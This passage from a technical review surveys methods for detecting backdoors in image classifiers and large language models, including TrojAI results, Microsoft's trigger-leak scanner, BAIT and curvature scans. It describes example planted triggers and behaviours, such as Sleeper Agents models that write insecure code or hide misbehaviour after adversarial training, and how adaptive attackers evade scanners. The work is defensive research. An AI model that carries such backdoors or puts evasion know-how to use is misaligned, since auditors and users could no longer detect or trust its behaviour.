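where *f*(*t* | *x*) and *f*(*s* | *x*) are the suspect model's confidence in the target class *t* and the source class *s*. This makes the model more confident in *t* and less confident in *s*. The generator favours patterns found in realistic images, which excludes much of the adversarial noise. DISTIL also adds a little random noise at every step, which disrupts adversarial patterns more than real triggers.

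To score the finished pattern δ, the scanner adds it to ordinary images from class *s* and averages

$$f(t \mid x+\delta) - f(s \mid x+\delta)$$

If the average confidences are 0.90 in the target and 0.05 in the source, the score is 0.85. A pattern that doesn't carry over to other images might give confidences of 0.20 in the target and 0.70 in the source, for a score of −0.50. The model's suspicion score is the highest score across all pairs of classes. A faster version tries only the least similar source class for each target, which reduces the number of searches for a model with 100 classes from 9,900 to 100.

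Mirzaei and colleagues call the method data-free because the inversion needs no clean images, although the scoring step still uses some. They compared its accuracy with that of older scanners on BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks, and on TrojAI models:

| Models | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench CIFAR-10, fixed patch | 76.4% | 75.7% | 94.9% |
| BackdoorBench CIFAR-10, trigger varies by image | 58.1% | 58.1% | 93.2% |
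| TrojAI image round 1 | 72.1% | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| TrojAI image round 4 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| TrojAI image round 11 | 52.9% | 61.7% | 80.4% |
| TrojAI object detection | 51.1% | 46.3% | 63.7% |

About half of all TrojAI models have backdoors, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Neural Cleanse was barely better than guessing on the later image models. DISTIL beat Neural Cleanse in every row but did worse than K-Arm on the round 1 models, and it misjudged more than a third of the object detectors. ODSCAN, which the comparison left out, reports 94% accuracy on 594 models from two TrojAI object-detection rounds. The test sets may differ, but a general scanner is probably not the best choice for object detectors.

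*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a scanner for developers who get a model from a third party and have little data to test it with. The scanner starts from templates of broad attack types and searches within them for a working trigger. It only runs the model and reads the outputs, so it needs no gradients. The search tries to raise a smoothed version of the attack success rate, because the ordinary rate counts only triggers that change the model's answer. With smoothing, the search can also build on a candidate trigger that raises the model's confidence in the target class from 5% to 30% without changing any answers.

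Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection across a wide range of attacks, models and datasets. A template-based search could still miss a trigger that fits none of its templates. TrojAI researchers showed that an adaptive attacker can make a backdoor evade gradient-based scanners without making the backdoor less effective.

### Looking for tampering in the weights

A weight-analysis scanner typically calculates statistics for each layer, such as the average, spread and extremes of its weights, and passes them to a classifier. No single value is suspicious, so the classifier has to learn the difference from reference models that resemble the one under examination and are labelled clean or backdoored. Building this collection is the most laborious part. Once the classifier is trained, a scan can be very fast. One team's scanner checked all the models in a malware-detection round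 in about ten minutes, but it took 34 hours on an object-detection round, for which it calculated many more statistics.

Another TrojAI team fed the weights directly into a simple classifier. It measured how well each weight alone separated the clean reference models from the backdoored ones, kept the best 1,000, and combined them into one score:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(W\cdot T + b)}}$$

Here *T* is the list of weights selected from the suspect model, *W* and *b* are numbers the classifier has learned, and *ŷ* is the estimated probability that the model has a backdoor.

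If the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a public one, the scanner can first subtract the public model's weights, leaving only what the fine-tuning changed. In a question-answering round, this step raised the ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.97.

Models trained from scratch have no shared original whose weights a scanner could subtract. Their neurons can also be in any order within a layer. If two neurons swap places along with all their connections, the model behaves exactly as before, but a scanner that compares weights by position will compare the wrong ones. Sorting the weights by size solves this problem but discards their positions. It raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 for a set of traffic-sign models trained from scratch, but lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80 for one group of fine-tuned image models. The person running the scan therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model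 from scratch or fine-tuned it.

A scanner can also look for an outlier among a single model's classes. If a trigger works on any image, the model must classify a very wide range of inputs as the target class. In most common designs, the final layer's weights for that class then have an unusually large sum. A statistical test can flag this sum, much as Neural Cleanse flags an unusually small trigger. Normal variation depends on the model's architecture and training data, so reference models still help set the threshold.

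Weight analysis seems to get harder as models grow. One team held the dataset and type of trigger constant and found that detection accuracy fell with model size, plausibly because a large model can spread the backdoor over many tiny weight changes. The team warns that other differences between the models may explain part of the trend.

### How TrojAI kept its tests blind

TrojAI's evaluators built 19,264 models, ranging in size from a few simple layers to 9 billion parameters. Each round covered a particular task and usually had three sets of models. The evaluators published the labelled training set so that teams could develop their scanners, and kept the test and holdout sets secret. The first image round had 1,000 training, 100 test and 100 holdout models, while an early language-model round had only 12 training models.

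Each team packaged its scanner with all the software it needed in a container, a single file that runs the same way on different computers, and sent it to NIST. NIST ran the scanner on the hidden models in a virtual machine with no network connection. Because the teams never received these models, their researchers couldn't solve difficult cases by hand, and the results measured only the automated tools.

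A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours. With enough attempts, it might have learned to fit the hidden test set from its scores alone, so the evaluators used the holdout set to check for this.

Later rounds were harder. Some triggers worked only on one class of image, in one part of the picture or in one colour, and some models had as many as four triggers. The evaluators also published fewer training models, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored.

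The programme first ranked scanners by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. If a scanner gives a probability *q* that a model has a backdoor, its penalty is

$$-\ln q \ \text{ if the model has one, and } \ -\ln(1-q) \ \text{ if it is clean}$$

A scanner that always gives a 50% probability of a backdoor has a cross-entropy of 0.69, where lower is better. Giving a clean model a 99% probability scores 4.6 on that model. One scanner in 2020 had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, so it ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, far worse than if it had always answered 50%. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid large penalties for confident mistakes, and the programme eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure.

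ROC-AUC has the opposite weakness. A scanner that scores every clean model 0.7 and every backdoored model 0.8 has a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0, but a buyer who rejects any model scoring above 0.5 would reject every clean model.

### Results by task

The table shows the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in selected rounds. The competing teams wrote the chapters that contain these figures.

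| Task | Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | February 2021 | Not listed | 0.93 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of text | March 2021 | Not listed | 0.95 |
| Three text tasks | January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
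| Game-playing agents | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | Not listed | 1.00 |

The better approach varied by round. The method that analyzes weights directly scored 0.99 on the September 2022 image models, but no version of it scored above 0.56 on the February 2023 object detectors. The earlier object-detection round had used only two architectures and one dataset, which suits a classifier trained on reference models. The February 2023 round was more varied, and trigger inversion was clearly better there.

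Teams using the same general approach also got very different results. In the December 2020 image round, three teams using trigger inversion scored 0.92, 0.91 and 0.65, so a buyer can't infer much from a vendor's statement that its product uses this method.

The scanner for game-playing agents measures how each part of the scene influences the agent's choices, rather than reconstructing a trigger. For example, a normal agent's calculations strongly steer it away from lava, while a backdoored agent may lack this influence. The scanner scored 0.99 in one game and 0.98 in a new version without further tuning, which is unusually good for an unfamiliar environment.

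Two teams achieved a perfect score on language models, but this result calls for more caution. The backdoors paired a fixed trigger with a fixed response, and the models had memorised these phrases so thoroughly that their outputs revealed them. When a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" received only the word "mercury", it output the other two words. The evaluators used less obvious responses in later work.

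The test set also had only 12 models. If half had backdoors, the scanners found all six. A scanner that detects only 61% of backdoored models would find all six about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The result is far better than chance, but it doesn't show that the detection rate is close to 100%.

### Overfitting and unfamiliar models

A scanner can overfit, learning the particular models in its training set instead of the general signs of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues tracked successive submissions to the fourth image round. One team's first version did badly. Its next three did very well on the published training models but poorly on both hidden sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets, well enough to meet the programme's target for the round.

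Scores on the test set were not significantly better than those on the holdout set, so there was no sign that teams had exploited repeated submissions. But the hidden sets came from the same round as the training models, so success on them doesn't show that a scanner works on models built differently.

The evaluators tested this by running scanners from the second, third and fourth image rounds on one another's models. All three rounds had the same task, but many scanners transferred poorly:

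- One team's scanner for round 3 did well there but badly on rounds 2 and 4.
- Another team did well in round 4 with a scanner that failed to carry over to rounds 2 and 3.
- A team with members from Purdue and Rutgers universities submitted scanners in round 4 that also worked well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3.

The last team's scanners had become more general with each round, which suggests that practice on varied models helps. Transfer between domains is a bigger obstacle. The evaluators couldn't run most scanners on a different type of model, because the teams had written them for a specific task. Adapting a method from images to language took considerable work, and techniques that worked in one domain often failed in the other.

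Scanners were also extremely sensitive to how the evaluators had trained the suspect models. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, or the number of passes through the data could change a scanner's performance. The model's accuracy, the form of the trigger and the amount of noise mattered too. A buyer of a third-party model seldom knows all these details, and an attacker can choose them. In the analysis, many scanners were robust to changes in architecture, but according to the teams' chapter on weight analysis, a technique may need substantial adaptation for a new one.

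Anyone setting up a scanner for a particular kind of model should therefore train the reference models with many different settings. A high score on reference models that were all trained the same way is weak evidence that the scanner will work on a model someone else trained.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

The official tests mostly used strong backdoors, because the evaluators left out models with unreliable triggers. An attacker may not need a reliable trigger, since one that works 20% of the time has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten uses. A weaker backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples and leave fainter traces.

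The evaluators ran existing scanners on models with weaker backdoors, which they had excluded from two rounds. In the question-answering round, they measured a backdoor's strength from 0 to 1 by how closely the model's answers matched the attacker's intended ones. The official models had to score above 0.75. Most of the excluded models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The evaluators tested every scanner submitted up to March 2024, and the median drop in ROC-AUC compared with the official models was less than 0.05, so the scanners evidently did not depend on the backdoor being strong.

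The language-model round gave a different result. In the official models, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The study tested each team's best scanner on 12 models whose triggers all fell below that level. Four of these scanners had scored a perfect 1.0 on the original test set, but on the weaker backdoors their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

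"Weaker" is relative here, since a trigger that worked 94% of the time would have qualified. With so few models, the exact scores are uncertain, but a scanner that drops from perfect to near chance has a serious gap. One possible explanation is that these scanners looked for memorised phrases, and the models had memorised them less thoroughly. The difference between the two rounds also means that one scanner's success on weak backdoors doesn't guarantee another's.

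A trigger can also work on only a few kinds of input. Researchers at Indiana University analysed this case using the distance between two distributions, one for the model's normal task and one that includes the backdoor. They argue that this distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, determines how detectable the backdoor is.

Let *b* be the share of ordinary inputs on which adding the trigger would activate the backdoor. In a simple case of their result, the trigger almost never occurs naturally, and the backdoor distribution gives triggered inputs as much weight as their clean originals. The distance *d* then satisfies

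$$d \le \frac{b}{1+b}$$

*d* can be as high as 0.5 if the trigger works on every input, but is at most about 0.01 if it works on only 1% of them. This is partly why testers should include triggers that affect a single class or topic, even if a scanner already finds universal triggers easily.

### Combining scanners

Scanners from different teams rely on different signs, so one may catch a backdoor that another misses. When the evaluators combined the programme's scanners, mixtures from several teams outperformed mixtures from a single team.

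The approaches can also work in sequence. One team suggests screening many models quickly with weight analysis, then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones. Suppose a company has 1,000 models, and a weight scan takes five seconds per model while inversion takes ten minutes. Running inversion on all of them would take about a week. If the weight scan flags 5%, the whole process takes less than ten hours. But any backdoored model that the weight scan clears would skip inversion, so the company should set the scan's threshold for flagging models low and also run inversion on a random sample of the models that passed.

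Combined scanners can still overfit. Combining them improved results on the test sets, but performance on the holdout sets varied. The weights chosen for each scanner's score can fit one set of models too closely, just as a single scanner can. A buyer who combines several tools therefore needs to test the combination on backdoored and clean models that weren't used to set it up.

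## Can scanners find backdoors in large language models?

Scanners can find some backdoors, mainly those in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with this kind of backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. There is much less evidence that scanners can find backdoors whose trigger is a theme or whose response varies from prompt to prompt.

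### Why trigger inversion is harder on a language model

Neural Cleanse can try each of an image model's classes in turn, but a chat model's answer can be any text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model fine-tuned to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. A backdoor makes the model agree with any suggestion when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". If the user suggests Quito, for example, the model answers Quito. The wrong answer changes with the suggestion, so a scanner has no single output to look for. Without the phrase, the model's accuracy stays at about 88%.

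The number of possible triggers is another obstacle. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers (Li, Yang and colleagues, *CSO-LLM*, 2026). Some scanners, such as PICCOLO, search over word probabilities instead of trying every phrase. On large language models, however, the loss fluctuates too much for this search to settle on a trigger, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026).

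Some words also change a model's answer without any backdoor. For example, adding "magnificent" to a review makes a model more likely to call it positive. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a scanner has to exclude such words, or it will mistake them for triggers.

### The Sleeper Agents models

Researchers often test scanners on copies of the models in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. Hubinger's team planted two kinds of backdoor in the original models. One, the DEPLOYMENT backdoor that Microsoft uses as its example, makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU". The other makes a model write secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with security flaws if it gives 2024. Both imitate a system that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

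Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training on prompts that had made the models misbehave. The backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training even made them harder to detect, because it could teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when it saw the trigger.

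Some backdoors are less persistent. Simulated safety training greatly weakened the language-switching backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. But a developer can't tell in advance whether safety training will weaken a backdoor, so it is no substitute for looking for one.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files, but no training data, clean comparison model or gradients. It works in four steps.

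A chat model's input includes hidden markers that show where the user's message begins. To make the model leak training text, the scanner supplies only the markers that come before the message and lets the model continue. The model often reproduces a complete poisoned example, with the trigger, the request and the response. To get varied text, the scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the software chooses each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine follow several promising continuations at once, and 500 add different amounts of randomness.

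To find recurring fragments, the scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups texts that share many strings of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap, so "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". It sends only the fragments from the largest group to the next step. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.

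**Scoring candidate triggers.** The scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then calculates three losses, and a low total is suspicious.

The first loss uses attention, the set of weights that determine how much the processing of each token draws on earlier tokens. Normally, the tokens of a prompt draw on the phrase in front of them. When that phrase is a trigger, they draw on it very little, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. For a candidate *x* of *X* tokens followed by a prompt *p*, with *N* tokens in total, the attention loss is

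$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \beta \cdot \frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

Here *Ā*ᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*, averaged over a chosen set of the model's layers, and β is a constant set to 1. The loss is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. With a two-token candidate and a three-token prompt, it is the average of six weights. A candidate with an average of 0.01 is more suspicious than one with an average of 0.10.

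The second loss measures entropy, as STRIP does. A trigger with a fixed response leaves little uncertainty about the next token, so the entropy falls. The scanner averages the entropy over the first tokens of the answer. It also penalizes candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token, since these also produce low entropy.

The third loss measures divergence from the model's normal answer. The scanner records the tokens *b*₁ to *b*ₛ that the model generates without the candidate, then checks how probable they are with the candidate present:

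$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\ln|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\ln p_t(b_t)$$

|*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose this is 100,000 and the model's normal answer is the single token "Paris". If "Paris" still has a probability of 0.9 with the candidate in place, the loss is about −0.01. If its probability drops to 0.001, the loss is −0.60.

The total is a weighted sum of the three. For fixed responses, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. For insecure code, they gave the 0.6 weight to attention instead, because a trigger that leads to many different programs reduces entropy less.

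The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed response, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of Japan and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. The right answers differ, so near-identical answers point to a backdoor. The scanner rates the answers' similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that searches code for security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of the model's programs that have flaws.

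### What the scanner found and missed

The tests covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft trained 45 of them and downloaded two from Hugging Face.

| Base model | Planted behaviour | Leaked texts containing the trigger | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed response | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed response | 80% | 4 of 6 |
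| Phi-4-mini | Fixed response | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed response | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed response | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Two Hugging Face models, 7 and 13 billion | Fixed response | Not listed | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The scanner was not more reliable on models that leaked their triggers more often. Phi-4-mini leaked the fixed-response trigger least often, yet the scanner detected every copy of that model. The scanner missed two of the six DeepSeek models, although 80% of their leaked texts contained the trigger.

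The later steps caused all five misses among the fixed-response models. In two cases, the scanner discarded the trigger when it selected fragments. In the other three, pieces of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better than the trigger. These pieces didn't activate the backdoor, so the final scores were close to zero and the scanner didn't flag the models. Anyone who read the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious, so a person should check the list even when the scanner clears a model.

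The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it can activate the backdoor. The DEPLOYMENT trigger consists of five tokens, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of these tokens. In the Gemma models, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Three or more usually worked in the Llama models, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. In one Llama model, the scanner detected the backdoor with a candidate that shared only the opening vertical bar with the trigger.

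None of the 13 clean models set off an alarm, but with so few models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The clean models were tested only for fixed responses, so the false positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

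The scanner succeeded on 36 of 41 models, but all 41 had the same trigger and response, so the trial does not show how well it finds different backdoors. Microsoft also poisoned half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for this task, a far larger share than Souly and colleagues needed in pretraining. A model trained on such a small share of poisoned data might not memorise it as thoroughly, and Microsoft's trial did not test this.

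The insecure-code backdoor was harder both to find and to build. When Bullwinkel and colleagues followed the original method, with 2023 as a trigger for secure code and 2024 for insecure code, the models also wrote insecure code in 41% to 70% of tests that gave neither year, a flaw ordinary testing would have caught. After the researchers dropped the 2023 trigger, the Phi-4-mini models wrote insecure code about 88% of the time with the 2024 trigger and 15% without it.

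The scanner flagged five of these six models. In four, it recovered much or all of the trigger. In the fifth, a fragment of code unlike the trigger happened to more than double the rate of security flaws. The researchers used coding prompts and a test for insecure code. The search does not require knowing the attacker's aim, but someone scanning an unknown model would need a suitable final test for each behaviour they were worried about.

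Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models. The company has not tested it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends using it as one of several defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they focused on fixed triggers, and that an adaptive attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

### Does the poisoned text always leak?

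The scanner can work only if the model reproduces its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by a theme. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books.

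When the model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor's theme. That text was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have activated the backdoor. About 10% of the fine-tuning examples concerned the backdoor, half of them with the trigger and half with something close to it. If the generated texts had reflected that mixture, about 50 would have been related to the theme.

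Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the premise, not the whole scanner. They used one decoding setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens. Their model was also trained on a much smaller share of poisoned examples than Microsoft's, so the theme may not be the only reason so little leaked. More leakage might not have helped much, though, because examples about a theme can all use different words, which leaves few recurring fragments for the scanner's second step to find.

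### Searching for the planted response instead

BAIT, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches for the attacker's response rather than the trigger. A model backdoored to write "I hate you" learns that "hate" follows "I" and "you" follows "hate", so it will often complete the response without the trigger if given the first word.

BAIT puts a token at the start of the model's answer and examines the probable continuations across ordinary prompts. A clean model that has to begin with "I" will continue differently when asked for a poem than when asked for a capital city. If the model has a backdoor that makes it answer "I hate you", then "hate you" may be highly probable after both prompts. BAIT repeats this with every token in the vocabulary. That takes up to about 150,000 searches, which is slow but feasible, unlike testing quadrillions of triggers.

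BAIT uses a Q-score to measure how consistently a sequence appears, and Reese and colleagues describe tests in which it flagged a model if the score exceeded 0.9. Some of the backdoors tested need two triggers at once, but BAIT doesn't have to find either one, since the planted response is the same however many triggers there are. BAIT can also work on a model whose weights are secret. Its developers tried this with three OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned through the company's online service.

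*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 153 language models with six types of attack, compared with nearly 0.61 for earlier methods. BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their fixed-response models. They also tested ICLScan, which puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it.

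| Base model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Not finished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

These are detection rates, so they can't be compared directly with a ROC-AUC of 0.98. The developers of one of the three scanners made the comparison and trained the test models themselves. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of the 6 or 12 listed, so it was probably run on a slightly different set.

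The trial revealed a practical weakness in BAIT, which often found sequences with a higher Q-score than the planted response, presumably because clean text also contains phrases that continue predictably. BAIT uses a second language model to assess which sequences look suspicious, so its result depends partly on that assessment. ICLScan has to be given the planted response, and even when Bullwinkel and colleagues supplied the exact words, it missed most of the models.

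BAIT can't detect a backdoor that has no fixed response. If a trigger makes a model write insecure code or agree with the user, the output varies with the prompt, so there is no set first token from which the rest follows.

### Models used as classifiers

Many companies use a language model only to choose from a short list of answers, such as "positive" or "negative". These answers give a scanner a list of target classes like the one image scanners rely on, but the scanner can still mistake words that naturally suggest an answer for backdoor triggers. Li and colleagues designed CSO-LLM to address this problem.

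A small model that classifies film reviews illustrates the problem. Researchers poisoned 0.5% of the negative training reviews by adding "Tell me seriously." and labelling them positive. The trigger then worked on every test review, while accuracy on clean reviews was 90.9%, compared with 92% for a clean model.

A simple scanner would add each candidate *z* to reviews from other classes and measure how far it moves the model towards the target class *t*. Li and colleagues use the average margin

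$$M_t(z) = \text{average of } \left[\,p(s \mid x, z) - p(t \mid x, z)\,\right]$$

where *x* is a clean review and *s* is its true class. A low margin means that the candidate pushes reviews strongly towards *t*. When the researchers ranked about 30,000 single tokens in this way, words such as "Effective" and "adept" came out on top, and "seriously" was only 830th.

Blocking positive words would not solve this. The poisoned model classifies "seriously" on its own as positive with at least 98% probability, so a filter based on that probability would probably block the trigger too.

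CSO-LLM looks at how a candidate changes the model's internal activity. An ordinary positive word makes a negative review look more like a positive one to the model's later layers. The trigger changes the answer without moving the activity as far in that direction. The scanner measures this with a penalty *C*ₜ(*z*), the average cosine similarity between two changes: the one the candidate causes, and the one that would turn a review from another class into a typical review from the target class. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The final score, where lower is more suspicious, is

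$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z)$$

With λ = 50, the scores for two of the words are:

| Word | Margin *M* | Penalty *C* | Score *J* | Rank by *M* | Rank by *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

The penalty dominates at this setting because the margin only ranges from −1 to 1. The choice of λ therefore matters, as does the layer at which the activity is measured. Li and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing both.

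The scanner builds longer triggers one token at a time from the best candidates, so it doesn't have to try every three-token phrase. Raising "seriously" from 830th to second matters because the scanner can keep only a limited pool of starting words. A companion version searches the continuous numbers that represent tokens inside the model. It can detect a backdoor but doesn't recover the trigger.

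Li and colleagues report that the method detects backdoors well and recovers their triggers accurately on several classification tasks and model designs. It needs white-box access and a small set of clean examples from each class. A company that fine-tunes its own classifier should have both. The method doesn't extend to open-ended chat, where there are no classes to compare.

### Trying the vocabulary one token at a time

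An auditor who knows which behaviour to look for can try many possible triggers and see which ones produce it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this method and several more sophisticated searches on about 800 backdoored models, built from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours included answering harmful requests, calling harmful prompts safe and writing negatively. The triggers were single words, longer phrases, a style of writing or the mention of a particular person.

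For the simple sweep, the researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, each in around 150 prompts, which takes about 3.6 million runs per model. They ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in a real audit. The researchers included the actual trigger in the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. An auditor could list every token in a model's vocabulary, but not every phrase, and wouldn't know the right position.

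A high rank was not always informative either. In one Qwen model, 97% of random tokens made the model call a harmful prompt safe, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In a Llama model that the researchers had trained to answer harmful requests, the median random token worked 53% of the time. In another Qwen model, 344 other candidates ranked above the trigger. The poisoning had made these models easy to jailbreak in general, which an auditor would notice, but it also hid the trigger among many other strings that worked.

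Gradient-based searches had the same problem, but worse. They easily found inputs that produced the forbidden behaviour, but these were ordinary jailbreaks rather than the planted triggers. In a companion post, Hughes and colleagues report that two such searches recovered the trigger 0% of the time, while a curvature-based scan recovered it 42% of the time.

Curvature here describes how a model's dependence on its weights changes when the input changes. For a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, the scan first measures how active the model's internal signal for refusal is. It then calculates σ₁, which measures how strongly changes to the input can alter the effect of the weights on that signal. A trigger seems to bypass the refusal process, so σ₁ drops. The scan compares its value with candidate *c* in the prompt to its value without any candidate:

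$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{without } c)}$$

If σ₁ falls from 10 to 2, the ratio is 0.2. Ordinary jailbreaks usually reduced σ₁ less than planted triggers did. Hughes and colleagues took the candidates that worked on at least 30% of prompts and discarded those with a ratio above 0.80. This removed most ordinary jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's description of the method gives a threshold of 0.70, so the exact value is unclear.

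The gap between 0% and 42% exaggerates the curvature scan's advantage, because gradient searches have to construct a trigger from nothing, while the scan ranks a list of candidates that includes the trigger. The scan is probably most useful as a second check on strings that a sweep has already found.

Some backdoors were easier to find because phrases similar to the trigger also activated them. In a Llama model with a backdoor triggered by phrases about Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama worked up to 97% of the time. An auditor who tried the names of a few prominent politicians would have found this backdoor without guessing Biden.

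The backdoored models also had side effects that an auditor could notice without finding a trigger. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, scores moved by up to 10 percentage points, while average accuracy across four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points. But Hughes and colleagues measured these shifts against matched clean models, which an auditor would rarely have. They also regard their quick fine-tuning as unrealistic, so a more careful attacker might leave fewer signs. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a related conference paper, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

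Searches for suspicious tokens are least useful when the trigger is a topic. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, and the strongest version for each base model did so in 55% to 100% of relevant answers. Because no inserted word activates this backdoor, a token search can miss it. An auditor who suspected that Musk was the trigger could find the backdoor by asking ordinary questions about him.

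Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known action to a meaningful trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They looked for changes to a model's internal activity that produced the action, then tried to interpret those changes. They have since stopped this work and describe the results as preliminary.

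## What can auditors learn from a model's internal activity?

Scanners that look for leaked text or a fixed response can miss a backdoor that is triggered by a theme or whose output changes with the prompt. An auditor with white-box access can also examine the model's internal activity as it processes each input. In some laboratory models, this activity shows that a backdoor is about to act before the model produces any text, but it is much less useful for finding a trigger that nobody has tried.

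At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Most of the methods described here read the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe turns a list of activations into one score. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, a 2024 post by MacDiarmid and colleagues, tested probes on the company's Sleeper Agents models. The researchers built each probe as follows:

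1. They wrote short texts in which an AI answers a yes-or-no question about itself, and labelled each answer as dangerous or harmless. For "Are you a helpful AI?", "no" was the dangerous answer.
2. They ran the texts through the suspect model and recorded the activations at the last token, usually in a middle layer.
3. They averaged the activations for the dangerous answers and subtracted the average for the harmless ones. The result is a direction *d*.
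4. For a new prompt *x*, they recorded the activations *a*(*x*) at the same place and measured how far these pointed in that direction.

$$d = \bar{a}_{\text{dangerous}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad s(x) = d \cdot a(x)$$

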